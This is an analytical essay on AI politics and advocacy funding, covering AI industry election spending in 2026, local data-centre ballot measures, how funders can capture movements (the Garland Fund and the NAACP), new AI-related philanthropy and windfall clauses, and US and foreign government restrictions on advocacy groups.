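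AI wasn't the only reason for the result. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans had more help from outside groups, but Democratic Senate candidates in competitive races outspent their opponents, so the election was not a case of voters without money beating candidates who had it.

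Even a hostile electorate may not get stricter national rules. A bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that his side can keep federal regulation light by finding 41 senators to block a bill, whereas Public First's side has to find 60 to pass one.

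### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025 it was the AI industry that needed to change the law. That May, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies supported this moratorium. The Senate's version instead used federal broadband money to pressure states. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so the moratorium had a real chance of passing.

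Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and many musicians. Tennessee had passed a law to protect singers from AI copies of their voices, and one of its senators, the Republican Marsha Blackburn, led the effort to remove the moratorium after agreeing to a compromise. The Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

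Campaigners had an easier task than usual, since they were defending laws that already existed. They also had allies that senators could not easily ignore. These were governors and attorneys general who wanted to keep their own powers, and many belonged to the party that controlled the Senate. Election spending by the AI networks can't explain the result, because Leading the Future did not launch until the following month.

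President Trump has continued to press for national rules that override state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them. Congress had not overridden them by the 2026 midterms, when Democrats won control of the House. An override that offers nothing in return now looks less likely to pass, though a strict national law could also fail in the Senate. If Congress passes neither, the state laws will remain in force unless courts strike them down.

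### Local votes on data centres

Residents who oppose data centres have used a more direct power, the vote. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before officials approved large industrial projects.

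Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in making the victory look heroic, but even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the local campaigns won almost everywhere with much less money. They won because voters had the power to refuse developers permission to build.

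Not all of these places banned data centres, despite reports that they did. Many of the measures apply only to centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. Some are much tougher. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) names five Ohio communities that approved outright bans. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that only another public vote can reverse it. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide on further measures in December. A statewide proposal in Ohio failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot but may return.

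A town can achieve only so much this way. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Developers can build elsewhere, and a ban can enrich the owners of existing data centres, who may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition. A town also can't tax the profits of an AI company based in another state. It can demand something in exchange for permission, and the National Law Review advises developers to offer benefits to local communities early. That could produce useful local income, but only where somebody wants to build.

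Most of these voters were also workers, or lived in households that depended on someone's work, so officials had reasons beyond elections to respect their decisions. The results therefore show that local votes can defeat a great deal of money while governments still need the voters for other reasons. Nobody has tested whether those votes would carry the same force in a state that did not need the voters' work.

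### Could the public's side keep up?

In 2026 supporters of stricter AI rules could match their opponents' spending mainly because another part of the AI industry funded them. The two networks argued about safety rules and whether states should be able to make them. But a campaign to tax AI companies and share out the money would cost Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and Anthropic might not want to sponsor it. Foundations could, although their grants bring other problems.

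Ordinary people could in principle fund their own advocacy. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, which 89 million people could match by giving about $5 each. James Talarico, whose Texas Senate campaign relied on a national network of small donors, won even though Musk spent $205 million supporting his opponent. But most of those donors had wages, and each person has a reason to leave the donating to others. If AI made its owners ten times richer, they could spend ten times as much without giving up a larger share of their wealth, while people on fixed state payments could not.

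Since 2017, Seattle has sent eligible residents four $25 vouchers for each city election, so that people without money can also donate to local candidates. A property tax pays for the vouchers. Griffith and Noonen (2022) estimated that the programme increased the number of donors by about 350%. Companies can still spend their own money. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's campaign in the city council elections, though most of the candidates the group supported lost.

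Advocates for the public may not need to match every dollar spent against them. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, the side with more money did no better than the other, and opponents of data centres won with far less money. An organization does need enough money to put measures on the ballot, inform voters and keep experts who can answer a company's lobbyists. Beyond that, a sponsor would probably do more good by funding an advocate for an issue that has none than by buying more advertisements on one everyone has already heard about.

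Even well-funded advocates would find it harder to win incomes for people without work than to stop a moratorium or a data centre. Opponents of the moratorium and of data centres won by preventing a change, but people whose wages had disappeared would need Congress to pass new taxes and payments. Anyone who wanted to stop them would only have to keep things as they were. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls it "drift" when lawmakers leave a policy alone while the world around it changes. If machines took over most work and Congress did nothing, people could lose their livelihoods without being defeated in any vote.

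## Do funders end up controlling the advocates they pay?

A campaign for new taxes and payments could need paid staff for decades, and people without wages would struggle to fund it. A sponsor could pay the staff, but might then decide what they worked on. *Movement capture* happens when a funder uses its money to shift a movement's goals towards the funder's own.

Suppose an association has 10,000 members who each pay $20 a year. If its leaders drop the issue members care about most and a third of the members leave, it loses about $67,000 of its $200,000 budget. Now suppose a foundation pays the whole $200,000 instead. All 10,000 members could be furious and the association would lose no money unless the foundation noticed and minded, but it could lose its whole budget if the foundation were unhappy.

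Leaders of a group funded by dues have reason to fear that members will leave and stop paying, which Hirschman calls exit. People who pay nothing can complain, but they have no money to withhold. Someone who has lost her leverage over employers and the state may therefore have none over her advocates either.

Funders can influence advocates in mundane ways. An organizer writing in The Forge recalls a press conference that seemed harmless but distracted from ideas the local coalition thought would work better. The organizer calls it a "crash course in how funders relate to organizing strategy."

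### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The most disputed example of capture is the NAACP's campaign against segregated schools. Its first large sponsor was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a Harvard student who objected to private property, had refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away. Baldwin set up the fund in 1922, and Garland told its directors not to use the money to control any group's policy.

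The NAACP's priority at the time was racial violence. It lobbied for a federal law against lynching, which passed the House but died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob was not a fair one. Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings and found that racial violence received more attention than labour, education or voting in every year from 1911 to 1931. Education then rose sharply. She argues that the Garland Fund was a principal cause of the change, and her evidence comes from both organizations' records:

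- In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the Fund's only black director, advised the Fund on how to spend its money on civil rights. The campaign against lynching came first among his five recommendations, and school funding came last.
- In May 1929 the Fund stopped accepting applications and began to choose its own projects.
- That October, one of its committees proposed spending about $300,000, mostly on lawsuits. It set aside $10,000 for lynching, the smallest item in the budget.
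- In 1930 the committee cut the plan to $100,000, for cases about schools, railway cars, juries and housing. Racial violence was no longer included.

Francis also quotes letters from March 1930. Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long over the proposal. White asked Ernst to explain exactly what he wanted and promised, "I will give you what you want." He later sent a draft, saying he had "no pride of authorship." The Fund's directors approved the plan six to five. A joint committee of three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP oversaw the grant.

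According to Francis, funders have the most influence over organizations that are young or short of money and have few other donors. The NAACP fit this description. It relied mainly on its members' contributions, and no foundation or individual had given it $1,000 or more before the Garland Fund did.

In *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, Witt (2022) argues that the NAACP's leaders chose to turn to education. In 1924, W.E.B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, asked the Fund to pay for a study of unequal schools, five years before the Fund began to design its own projects. That December, Johnson told the Fund that helping black schools would help black workers take their place in the labour movement.

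Most of the Fund's directors cared mainly about labour, and many distrusted courts. Witt thinks the NAACP's leaders won them over by presenting school lawsuits as a way to make black workers easier to organize. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025), he describes this as a deliberate strategy to tie black Americans' interests to those of white workers, in a country that was nearly 90% white.

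The size of the grant also supports Witt's account. The stock market crash shrank the Fund, which eventually paid barely $30,000 for the lawsuits, about 3% of its total spending. The NAACP and its Legal Defense Fund continued the campaign for more than two decades. Such a small grant could hardly have kept them working on schools for so long if their leaders had thought it a mistake.

The letters are good evidence that the Fund shaped the proposal, but they do not show that White opposed work on schools. Francis reads White's delay as quiet resistance, although White also told Ernst that he had already supplied the costs and found the new request unclear. Johnson sat on the committee that wrote the plan, so it is hard to say that outsiders imposed it. But he was outnumbered there, and he privately advised White to include the NAACP's own plans in the proposal alongside the "legalistic" ones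 that Ernst wanted. Most plausibly, school inequality already concerned the NAACP, and the Fund's money moved it from near the bottom of the NAACP's priorities to the top.

A captured movement can still do a great deal of good. The school campaign led to *Brown*, and *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025) dismisses as "facile" the complaint that the campaign put courtroom victories ahead of deeper change. The NAACP also kept lobbying Congress about lynching, though with less money and staff than before. Nobody can know what a well-funded campaign against racial violence would have achieved, but the people most at risk of being lynched had very little say in whether anyone funded one.

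### How grants decide which groups grow

A funder can also change a movement without persuading any organization to act differently, by giving money to groups it already likes. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined the black movement from the 1950s to 1980. They found that foundations mostly reacted to protest already under way and gave largely to moderate organizations with professional staff. Jenkins and Eckert call this *channelling*. Professional groups were good at lawsuits and at getting new laws enforced, but much less able to bring large crowds onto the streets.

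The Rockefeller Archive Center describes the same preference in the Ford Foundation's late-1960s grants, which favoured established organizations working in education and law. Francis cites a harsher account by Robert Allen, who argued in 1969 that Ford used its money to tame the Congress of Racial Equality and turn it from black power towards black capitalism.

Jenkins and Eckert did not conclude that grants killed the movement, which had other problems, including white hostility and disagreement about what to do after the main civil rights laws had passed. The movement also needed lawyers to defend many of its gains, as the slow desegregation of southern schools showed. Channelling is most harmful when a movement still needs to cause disruption and nobody will fund it.

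Even then, moderates may benefit financially from radicals whom their sponsors would never fund. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines traced the outside income of seven civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. Moderate groups received much more from foundations, companies and the government as riots broke out in cities and younger activists embraced Black Power. Meanwhile, donors abandoned the more militant groups. Other scholars have also argued that militancy raised support and funding for moderates, as Chenoweth and Schock (2017) note.

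The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Donors may have been responding to the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, or to black poverty itself. A reviewer in Southern Changes also questioned how Haines chose the organizations he compared in his later book on the subject. If Haines is right, a sponsor who judges moderate groups only by their own work will credit them with some of what the radicals achieved.

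Advocates can neglect people without encouragement from a funder. For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organizations that spoke for women, racial minorities or poor people. The organizations worked harder on issues affecting the better-off people they represented than on issues affecting the worst-off. Women's groups, for example, were more active on affirmative action in universities than on welfare reform. Their leaders generally wanted to help the poorest women, but tended to see those women's problems as a narrow concern or another organization's job.

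In an organization for people displaced by AI, former programmers with savings and contacts might dominate the meetings, while cleaners who had never earned much stayed away. Relying on dues could make this worse, because the budget would depend most on members who could still pay. A sponsor could help by requiring the group to spend part of its grant on its poorest members. A funder's control can therefore sometimes help the people an organization represents, although they still depend on the funder's judgment.

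### What the new sponsors pay for

Three large sponsors of work on AI and the public appeared between late 2025 and mid-2026. Together they have pledged about $1.25 billion, very little of which has visibly gone to organized representation.

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the programme's priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. The foundations will each grant much of the money directly, and a shared fund will distribute the rest. In May 2026 the fund announced its first $18 million, awarding $8 million immediately and keeping $10 million for a later open competition.

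Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes what each recipient will do. The $8 million divides roughly as follows:

| Main purpose | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public discussion of AI, starting in libraries | AI Civics, led by Data & Society | $3 million |
| Research and policy analysis | AI Now, the Council on Foreign Relations, the DAIR Institute, Partnership on AI | $2 million |
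| Advocacy and holding companies to account | Center for Democracy and Technology, TechEquity, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $1.5 million |
| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | $0.5 million |
| Guidance for colleges | Student Defense | $0.5 million |
| Art and public memory | Kinfolk Tech | $0.5 million |

Some of these groups fit more than one row. AI Now's research is meant to influence policy, and DAIR wants to build "grassroots knowledge and power." If both counted as advocates, advocacy would receive $2.5 million, less than a third of the total. None of the groups is described as recruiting members or organizing people who have lost their jobs. The foundations may pay for such work separately, and the open competition could add more. But these first grants will mostly help people understand and discuss AI, which may improve their arguments but won't give anyone a new reason to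 listen to them.

In May 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised at least $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* (2026), the money will go towards measuring and forecasting AI's economic effects, supporting workers and communities through near-term disruption, and finding ways to share the gains widely. The last could include paying advocates, but it could equally mean commissioning economists.

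RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit, began in June 2026 with more than $500 million. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the nonprofit will pay for new forms of education and training, working with states and major employers instead of the federal government.

Retraining can restore someone's economic leverage, which no advocate can do. If a displaced clerk becomes an electrician and employers are short of electricians, she can bargain again. As long as AI leaves plenty of jobs that people do better, training could be a better use of $500 million than lobbying. Training would be nearly useless if machines did most work more cheaply. Employers who help design the training also have no reason to make it a place where workers organize.

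Jenkins and Eckert's findings would lead one to expect these choices. Research, public education and training offend few people, and each produces something a foundation can show its board. An organization of unemployed people, by contrast, might picket one of the foundation's partners.

### What if the sponsor owns AI shares?

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. At that price, a law that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion, about five times the $250 million it later promised to workers.

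The foundation could still support such a law. Its directors have a legal duty to its charitable purpose, and they could decide that a fairer economy matters more than a higher share price. But most of them also sit on the company's board. Advocates who hoped for a grant would have good reason to ask for something milder than a heavy tax on AI companies, even if nobody at the foundation told them to.

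Any fund that holds AI shares would have some version of this problem. Suppose a fund owns $10 billion of them and spends 4% of its value, or $400 million, on advocates each year. If the advocates win a tax that lowers the shares' value by a fifth, their own budget falls to $320 million.

The fund also has a good reason to own the shares. If AI companies tripled in value because they had replaced millions of workers, the fund would triple as well, just as more people came to need it. A fund that held only government bonds would have no conflict of interest, but its opponents would soon be able to outspend it many times over. Selling the AI shares and buying the whole stock market wouldn't remove the conflict, since in an automated economy AI companies could make up most of the market.

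A *windfall clause* would give advocates a claim on AI profits without making them shareholders. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that a company sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, the company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

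If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last $1 trillion, for a total of $209 billion a year. One percent of that would pay for about $2 billion of advocacy, more than the three new sponsors have pledged in total.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might sign because the promise costs little when such profits are unlikely, and because it could win goodwill from employees, the public and governments. They also think American law would generally allow directors to make such a promise. But the clause would pay almost nothing until a company was extraordinarily rich, and by then most people might have little economic leverage left. The payments would still grow with the company's profits, so the conflict of interest would shrink but not disappear.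 Somebody would also have to stop the company from hiding its profits or rewriting the promise.

OpenAI has already changed a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced this cap with ordinary shares. In return, the nonprofit received its stake and a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The nonprofit may do better under the new terms if OpenAI is very successful, but it would probably do worse if profits reach the extreme levels a windfall clause is meant for, because other shareholders' returns are no longer capped.

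### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also burden advocates it doesn't fund. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The nonprofits included the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the petition against the restructuring, and two small watchdogs, Encode and the Midas Project.

OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to block the restructuring and owned a competing AI company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several organizations had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the organizations and whether they were working with Musk. Kwon called such subpoenas normal in litigation.

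The question about funding was reasonable. If a foundation can capture a movement, so can a rival billionaire, and the Future of Life Institute, which also received OpenAI's demands, had taken $10 million from Musk a decade earlier. But Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them, and OpenAI asked for much more than donors' names. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a demand for material that included his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted records of his contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

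It isn't clear whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which hurts an organization with a handful of staff far more than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials and employees may also stop talking to a group if they fear a court will make it hand over their messages. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the affair didn't "seem great."

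Around the same time, OpenAI's nonprofit was inviting community organizations to apply for a $50 million fund. It later awarded about $40 million in grants that recipients could spend as they liked, which gave them more freedom than most grants do. But a small charity deciding whether to criticize OpenAI would still have known that the same organization could fund it or subpoena it.

### How could advocates become more independent?

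A sponsor can give up some control by handing over an endowment that it can't take back. This is expensive, since advocates who spent 4% a year would need $1.25 billion to get $50 million annually, but they could then offend the donor without losing their jobs. An endowment doesn't fully solve the problem, because permanent trustees can become as remote from the people they serve as any donor. Garland gave his money away and tried to forbid interference, but seven years later the Garland Fund's directors began choosing projects for the groups they supported.

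Grants without conditions reduce funders' control if they last several years. Du Bois preferred money that black organizations could spend independently to grants that required them to cooperate with a white board. But such grants free an organization's leaders from the funder without making them answer to the organization's members.

If the beneficiaries elected the board, people who could not withhold dues could withhold votes, and leaders who ignored them might lose their positions. Getting people to take part is difficult. When several American cities held elections in poor neighbourhoods for the boards of their antipoverty programmes in the mid-1960s, turnout was 2.7% in Philadelphia and 0.7% in Los Angeles. With turnout that low, a small faction or a company with a mailing list could take over the board. An elected board would probably need paid organizers to reach voters, and perhaps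 some reserved seats for the poorest, given what Strolovitch found.

If advocates had several rival funders, they could leave a foundation that demanded a change of priorities and go to another, which the NAACP could not do in 1930. This is the easiest remedy to start with because no donor has to give up power permanently, but it works only if the funders want different things. Humanity AI's shared fund saves applicants from writing ten proposals, but it also replaces ten separate decisions with one. Rival AI companies may disagree about safety rules, as their election spending shows, and still agree that nobody should tax them heavily. Vouchers that let citizens choose which advocates to support would involve many more people in the decision, if the government kept paying for them.

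An endowment with an elected board would offer the most protection, since the donor could not withdraw the money and the trustees could not ignore the people it was for. Few donors would create one voluntarily, because they would be paying for decisions they might hate. A government can sometimes require an endowment, as California did when health providers gave up their nonprofit status in the 1990s. One of them, the insurer Blue Cross of California, had to put about $3 billion into two new foundations. The first foundation sold the insurer's shares over several years and passed most of the proceeds to the second, so neither depended on the company for long. Patients do not elect either board, but California could have asked for elections too, because the insurer needed the state's consent.

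## Can a government cut off advocacy once it starts to work?

A government that can make a company endow independent advocates can also tax the endowment, limit how the advocates spend it or close them down. It has the most reason to do so when the advocates are winning. Officials rarely mind a legal aid office that helps tenants fill in forms, but they will start to question its funding if it wins tenants $100 million a year in court.

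The exit-voice game left out the state's option to silence advocates. When people can't leave, the state gets L, the value of their loyalty, if it gives way, and 1 + L − p if it ignores them, where p is the penalty for ignoring them. Suppose it can also silence their advocates, at a loss of k from legal fees, bad publicity and lost votes. If it does, it gets 1 + L − k.

If p is 3 and k is 0.4, the state's best option is to silence the advocates, and that would still be true if a sponsor raised p to 10. The advocates win only if p and k are both greater than 1. Success puts them in more danger because it gives the state more to gain by silencing them. If they could win something worth 1 every year for ten years, silencing them once would spare the state about 10 in concessions, so k would have to be greater than 10 to protect them.

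Between 1967 and 1996, the US Congress restricted three kinds of paid advocacy that had begun to impose such costs.

### City governments and the Community Action Program

The Community Action Program began in 1964 as part of President Johnson's War on Poverty. The federal government paid local antipoverty agencies directly instead of sending the money through governors and mayors, and the law called for "maximum feasible participation" by the poor. Many agencies mainly ran services, but some helped poor residents organize against their city governments.

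LaRochelle (2023), in *A Mission Without Precedent*, describes how opposition grew after the riots of summer 1967. Polls found that 71% of white Americans thought somebody had organized the riots, and critics blamed antipoverty workers. Sargent Shriver, who ran the programme, cited official investigations that had cleared them. But Edith Green, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, objected more broadly to using federal money to pay people outside government to work at "changing the political structure" and overturning the decisions of elected officials.

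The Green Amendment of 1967 let a state or local government act as the community action agency or choose another body to do so. A 1966 change had reserved a third of each agency's board for representatives of the poor. The Green Amendment gave the other two-thirds to public officials and to business, labour and civic groups. The Johnson administration publicly criticized the amendment but privately supported it because it expected Congress to abolish the programme otherwise.

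The amendment let city governments take control, but LaRochelle notes that it did less damage than antipoverty workers had feared. His earlier article, *Reassessing the History of the Community Action Program, 1963–1967* (2018), uses data from 98 agencies to show that the amendment made the programme less experimental. A mayor may not have needed to take over an agency, because an agency that could lose its official status already had a reason to avoid a fight with him.

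Community action agencies proved hard to close. In January 1973 President Nixon announced that he would end their federal funding, and the programme's acting director told them to prepare to shut down. Several agencies sued, alongside the unions of federal employees who ran the programme. That April a judge ruled the closure illegal because Congress had not approved it. In 1981 President Reagan got Congress to abolish the federal agency in charge. But Congress reserved 90% of the replacement money for organizations with the same kind of board, and about a thousand community action agencies still operate today.

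By the 1970s these agencies had employees, clients and political allies all over the country, which made them hard to close. Those allies mostly valued services such as nursery schools and help with heating bills. An advocacy group that also provides services may therefore be harder to abolish, but its allies may not defend its advocacy, and its managers may give it up to protect the services.

### Foundations and voter registration

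Starting in 1962, the Voter Education Project used foundation grants to pay for registering black voters across the South. This threatened politicians who had relied on keeping black people from voting, and after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 they had fewer direct ways to stop it.

An election in the North gave them allies. In 1967 the Ford Foundation gave $175,000 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, partly to register voters before a close mayoral race. Carl Stokes won and became the first black mayor of a major American city. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, later told Congress that Stokes's defeated opponent was among those who urged Ford to continue the grant, but many members still thought Ford had bought the election.

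The Tax Reform Act of 1969 restricted foundation spending on voter registration. A private foundation can support a voter registration drive only through a nonpartisan group that works in at least five states, and no one foundation can provide more than a quarter of that group's support. Faulkenbury (2019) argues in *What Does Tax Policy Have to Do with the Civil Rights Movement?* that two southern senators, Russell Long and Herman Talmadge, pressed for harsh rules because they knew what the Voter Education Project had achieved. Presenting the rules as tax reform protected the senators from accusations of racism.

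Congress had other reasons to regulate foundations. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation* describes eight years of investigations by Congressman Wright Patman, who found families using foundations for private benefit. The Treasury disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no tax in 1967. After Senator Robert Kennedy's assassination, Ford had also given more than $130,000 to eight of his former aides, which looked like a political favour. Most of the act dealt with abuses such as these, and many members who voted for it probably had no particular wish to harm southern voter registration. The foundations' bad reputation made it easier for Long and Talmadge to get the votes they needed.

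The Voter Education Project lasted until 1992, but Faulkenbury thinks it never recovered. It had to separate from its parent organization, and foundations became more cautious. Because of the quarter limit, the project needed at least four funders. Having several funders can protect a group from capture by one of them, but fundraising now took up time that the project's staff had previously spent helping communities. The five-state rule is still law, and it prevents a foundation from paying a group that works only in Mississippi to run a registration drive there. Such a group has to find other donors or work through a national organization.

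### Legal aid without class actions

In 1974 Congress set up the Legal Services Corporation to pass federal money to local legal aid offices. It made the corporation a separate body to shield poor people's lawyers from politics. According to *1981-1996*, a history by legal aid's supporters, conflict grew as the programme expanded into new places. When its lawyers represented migrant farmworkers and immigrants, employers and local politicians complained to Congress. Reagan tried to abolish the corporation. Congress refused but cut its funding by a quarter, from $321 million to $241 million. The legal profession defended it, as did Warren Rudman, a conservative Republican senator.

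The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 planned to phase out the Legal Services Corporation over three years. Enough of their colleagues wanted to keep it that in 1996 they settled for a 30% budget cut, from $400 million to $278 million, and a long list of restrictions. Legal aid organizations that took federal money could no longer bring class actions, represent prisoners or most undocumented immigrants, or do most kinds of lobbying. They were also barred from challenging welfare reform, which Congress passed the same year. In one year, these organizations lost 900 lawyers and closed 300 offices.

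The ban on class actions shows how a government can keep funding advocates while making them much less of a threat. Suppose a state wrongly cuts the benefits of 10,000 people by $200 each. A class action could cost it $2 million. If lawyers must sue for one person at a time and reach only 100 of them, the state repays $20,000 and keeps $1.98 million. Those 100 clients get what they would have got from a class action, so the legal office looks just as useful to anyone who counts satisfied clients.

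Congress also applied the restrictions to money an office gets from other sources. In the early 1980s, states had begun to collect interest on funds that lawyers briefly hold for their clients and to spend it on legal aid. This interest became the second-largest source of income for the offices the corporation supports, and it doesn't need a yearly vote in Congress. But an office that accepts any money from the corporation can't use that interest, or a private donation, to bring a class action. According to *1996*, a list of the restrictions, it can only pass the money to a separate organization. The courts approved rules that require the two organizations to be legally, financially and physically separate, which means paying for two sets of offices.

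In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a rule that barred legal aid lawyers from challenging the validity of welfare law when they represented someone who had lost welfare payments. The majority objected that the rule protected the government's laws from examination by judges. Justice Scalia replied, according to MTSU's account of the case, that the Court had already let the government limit what doctors could say in a programme it funded. After the ruling, lawyers could use any argument for an individual client, but the Legal Services Corporation told offices that the general ban on efforts to reform welfare still applied. In 2009, Congress again allowed offices to collect fees from opponents who lose, but the bans on class actions and most lobbying remain.

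The corporation's budget is in danger again. In 2025 the White House proposed closing it, and more than 30 state chief justices asked Congress to keep it, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Chief Justices Ask Congress to Keep Legal Services Funding* (2025). Congress gave it $540 million for fiscal 2026, only 3.6% less than the year before. In April 2026 the White House again asked to close it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Again Wants to Cut Legal Aid Funder Seeking $2.1 Billion* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee then approved $268 million for fiscal 2027, about half the current amount, according to Legal Services Corporation's *House advances funding bill*. Legal aid offices have also reported losing more than 30% of their income from other sources since 2023, the corporation told Law360 in *LSC Decries House Subcommittee's Proposed Budget Cut*.

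### Laws against foreign money

Governments elsewhere have often started by restricting advocates' foreign funding. *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), by Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign money for domestic nonprofits between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received more aid were more likely to adopt such a law, especially after a competitive election. Dupuy and her co-authors think leaders who have just survived such an election see foreign-funded groups as helping their opponents.

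Their explanation is plausible, but a statistical link between aid and restrictions doesn't show why leaders imposed the restrictions. Some may have sincerely objected to foreigners paying for domestic politics, and rich democracies also limit foreign money in elections. The study covers only foreign funding, so it can't show how often governments restrict groups that raise money at home.

Using data from 1990 to 2013, Suparna Chaudhry found in *The Assault on Civil Society* (2022) that governments tend to attack nonprofits' staff when they face immediate threats, such as protests, and to pass laws against nonprofits when the threat is slower, such as a group that may affect the next election. Violence can anger the public and foreign governments, while a new registration requirement attracts little attention. In the extended game, administrative restrictions keep k low. Much of the work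 that sponsors pay for, such as monitoring, lawsuits and voter education, poses the slower kind of threat.

Under Ethiopia's 2009 law, one of the strictest, groups that got more than 10% of their income from abroad could not work on human rights or several other political subjects. Few Ethiopians could afford to replace the foreign donors. *Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most local human rights groups disappeared, along with many sham organizations that had existed mainly to collect grants. Many of the survivors changed their names or moved into permitted work such as development. As with American legal aid, services continued while advocacy shrank. A new government repealed the law in 2019.

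Government restrictions don't always silence critics. *Silencing Their Critics* (Hannah Smidt and colleagues, 2021) examined whether they reduce criticism by international human rights groups, which depend on local groups for information. When governments imposed only a few kinds of restriction, criticism increased because local groups protested and found other ways to send out evidence. Criticism fell when governments imposed many kinds at once. This suggests that advocates should resist the first restrictions strongly, while they still can. But criticism might also fall because a government has frightened people in ways the data don't record.

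A government that cracks down on advocacy may also lose foreign aid. Dupuy and Prakash (2018) found that aid from individual donor governments fell by about a third after a country restricted foreign funding of NGOs. That is a substantial loss for a poor country. A government with large revenue from AI companies would not need aid, so donors could do little to protect advocates there.

### The United States and the European Union in 2025 and 2026

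In September 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum directing investigators to look for the organizations and donors behind political violence. He also told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to make sure that no tax-exempt group was financing it. He had already called for criminal charges against the investor George Soros, and *The New York Times* reported that a senior Justice Department official had asked prosecutors to plan investigations of Soros's Open Society Foundations. The foundations denied supporting violence.

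Governments have good reason to stop people from funding violence, but the memorandum lists "anti-capitalism" among the beliefs it associates with violent groups. Opponents could easily apply that word to a peaceful campaign for heavy taxes on AI companies. Donors might then avoid the campaign even if prosecutors charged no one.

Congress was less willing to act against foundations. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed letting the Treasury revoke the tax exemption of groups it judged to support terrorism, then dropped the proposal. The House voted to raise the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, which would have increased the annual tax on $350 million of such income from about $5 million to $35 million. The Senate removed the increase.

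American law gives privately funded groups some protection. It forbids the president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and the IRS can't revoke a group's tax exemption without a process that the group can challenge in court. In August 2025 a judge blocked the Federal Trade Commission's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, because she thought the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. These protections raise k, though a small group may run out of money before it wins.

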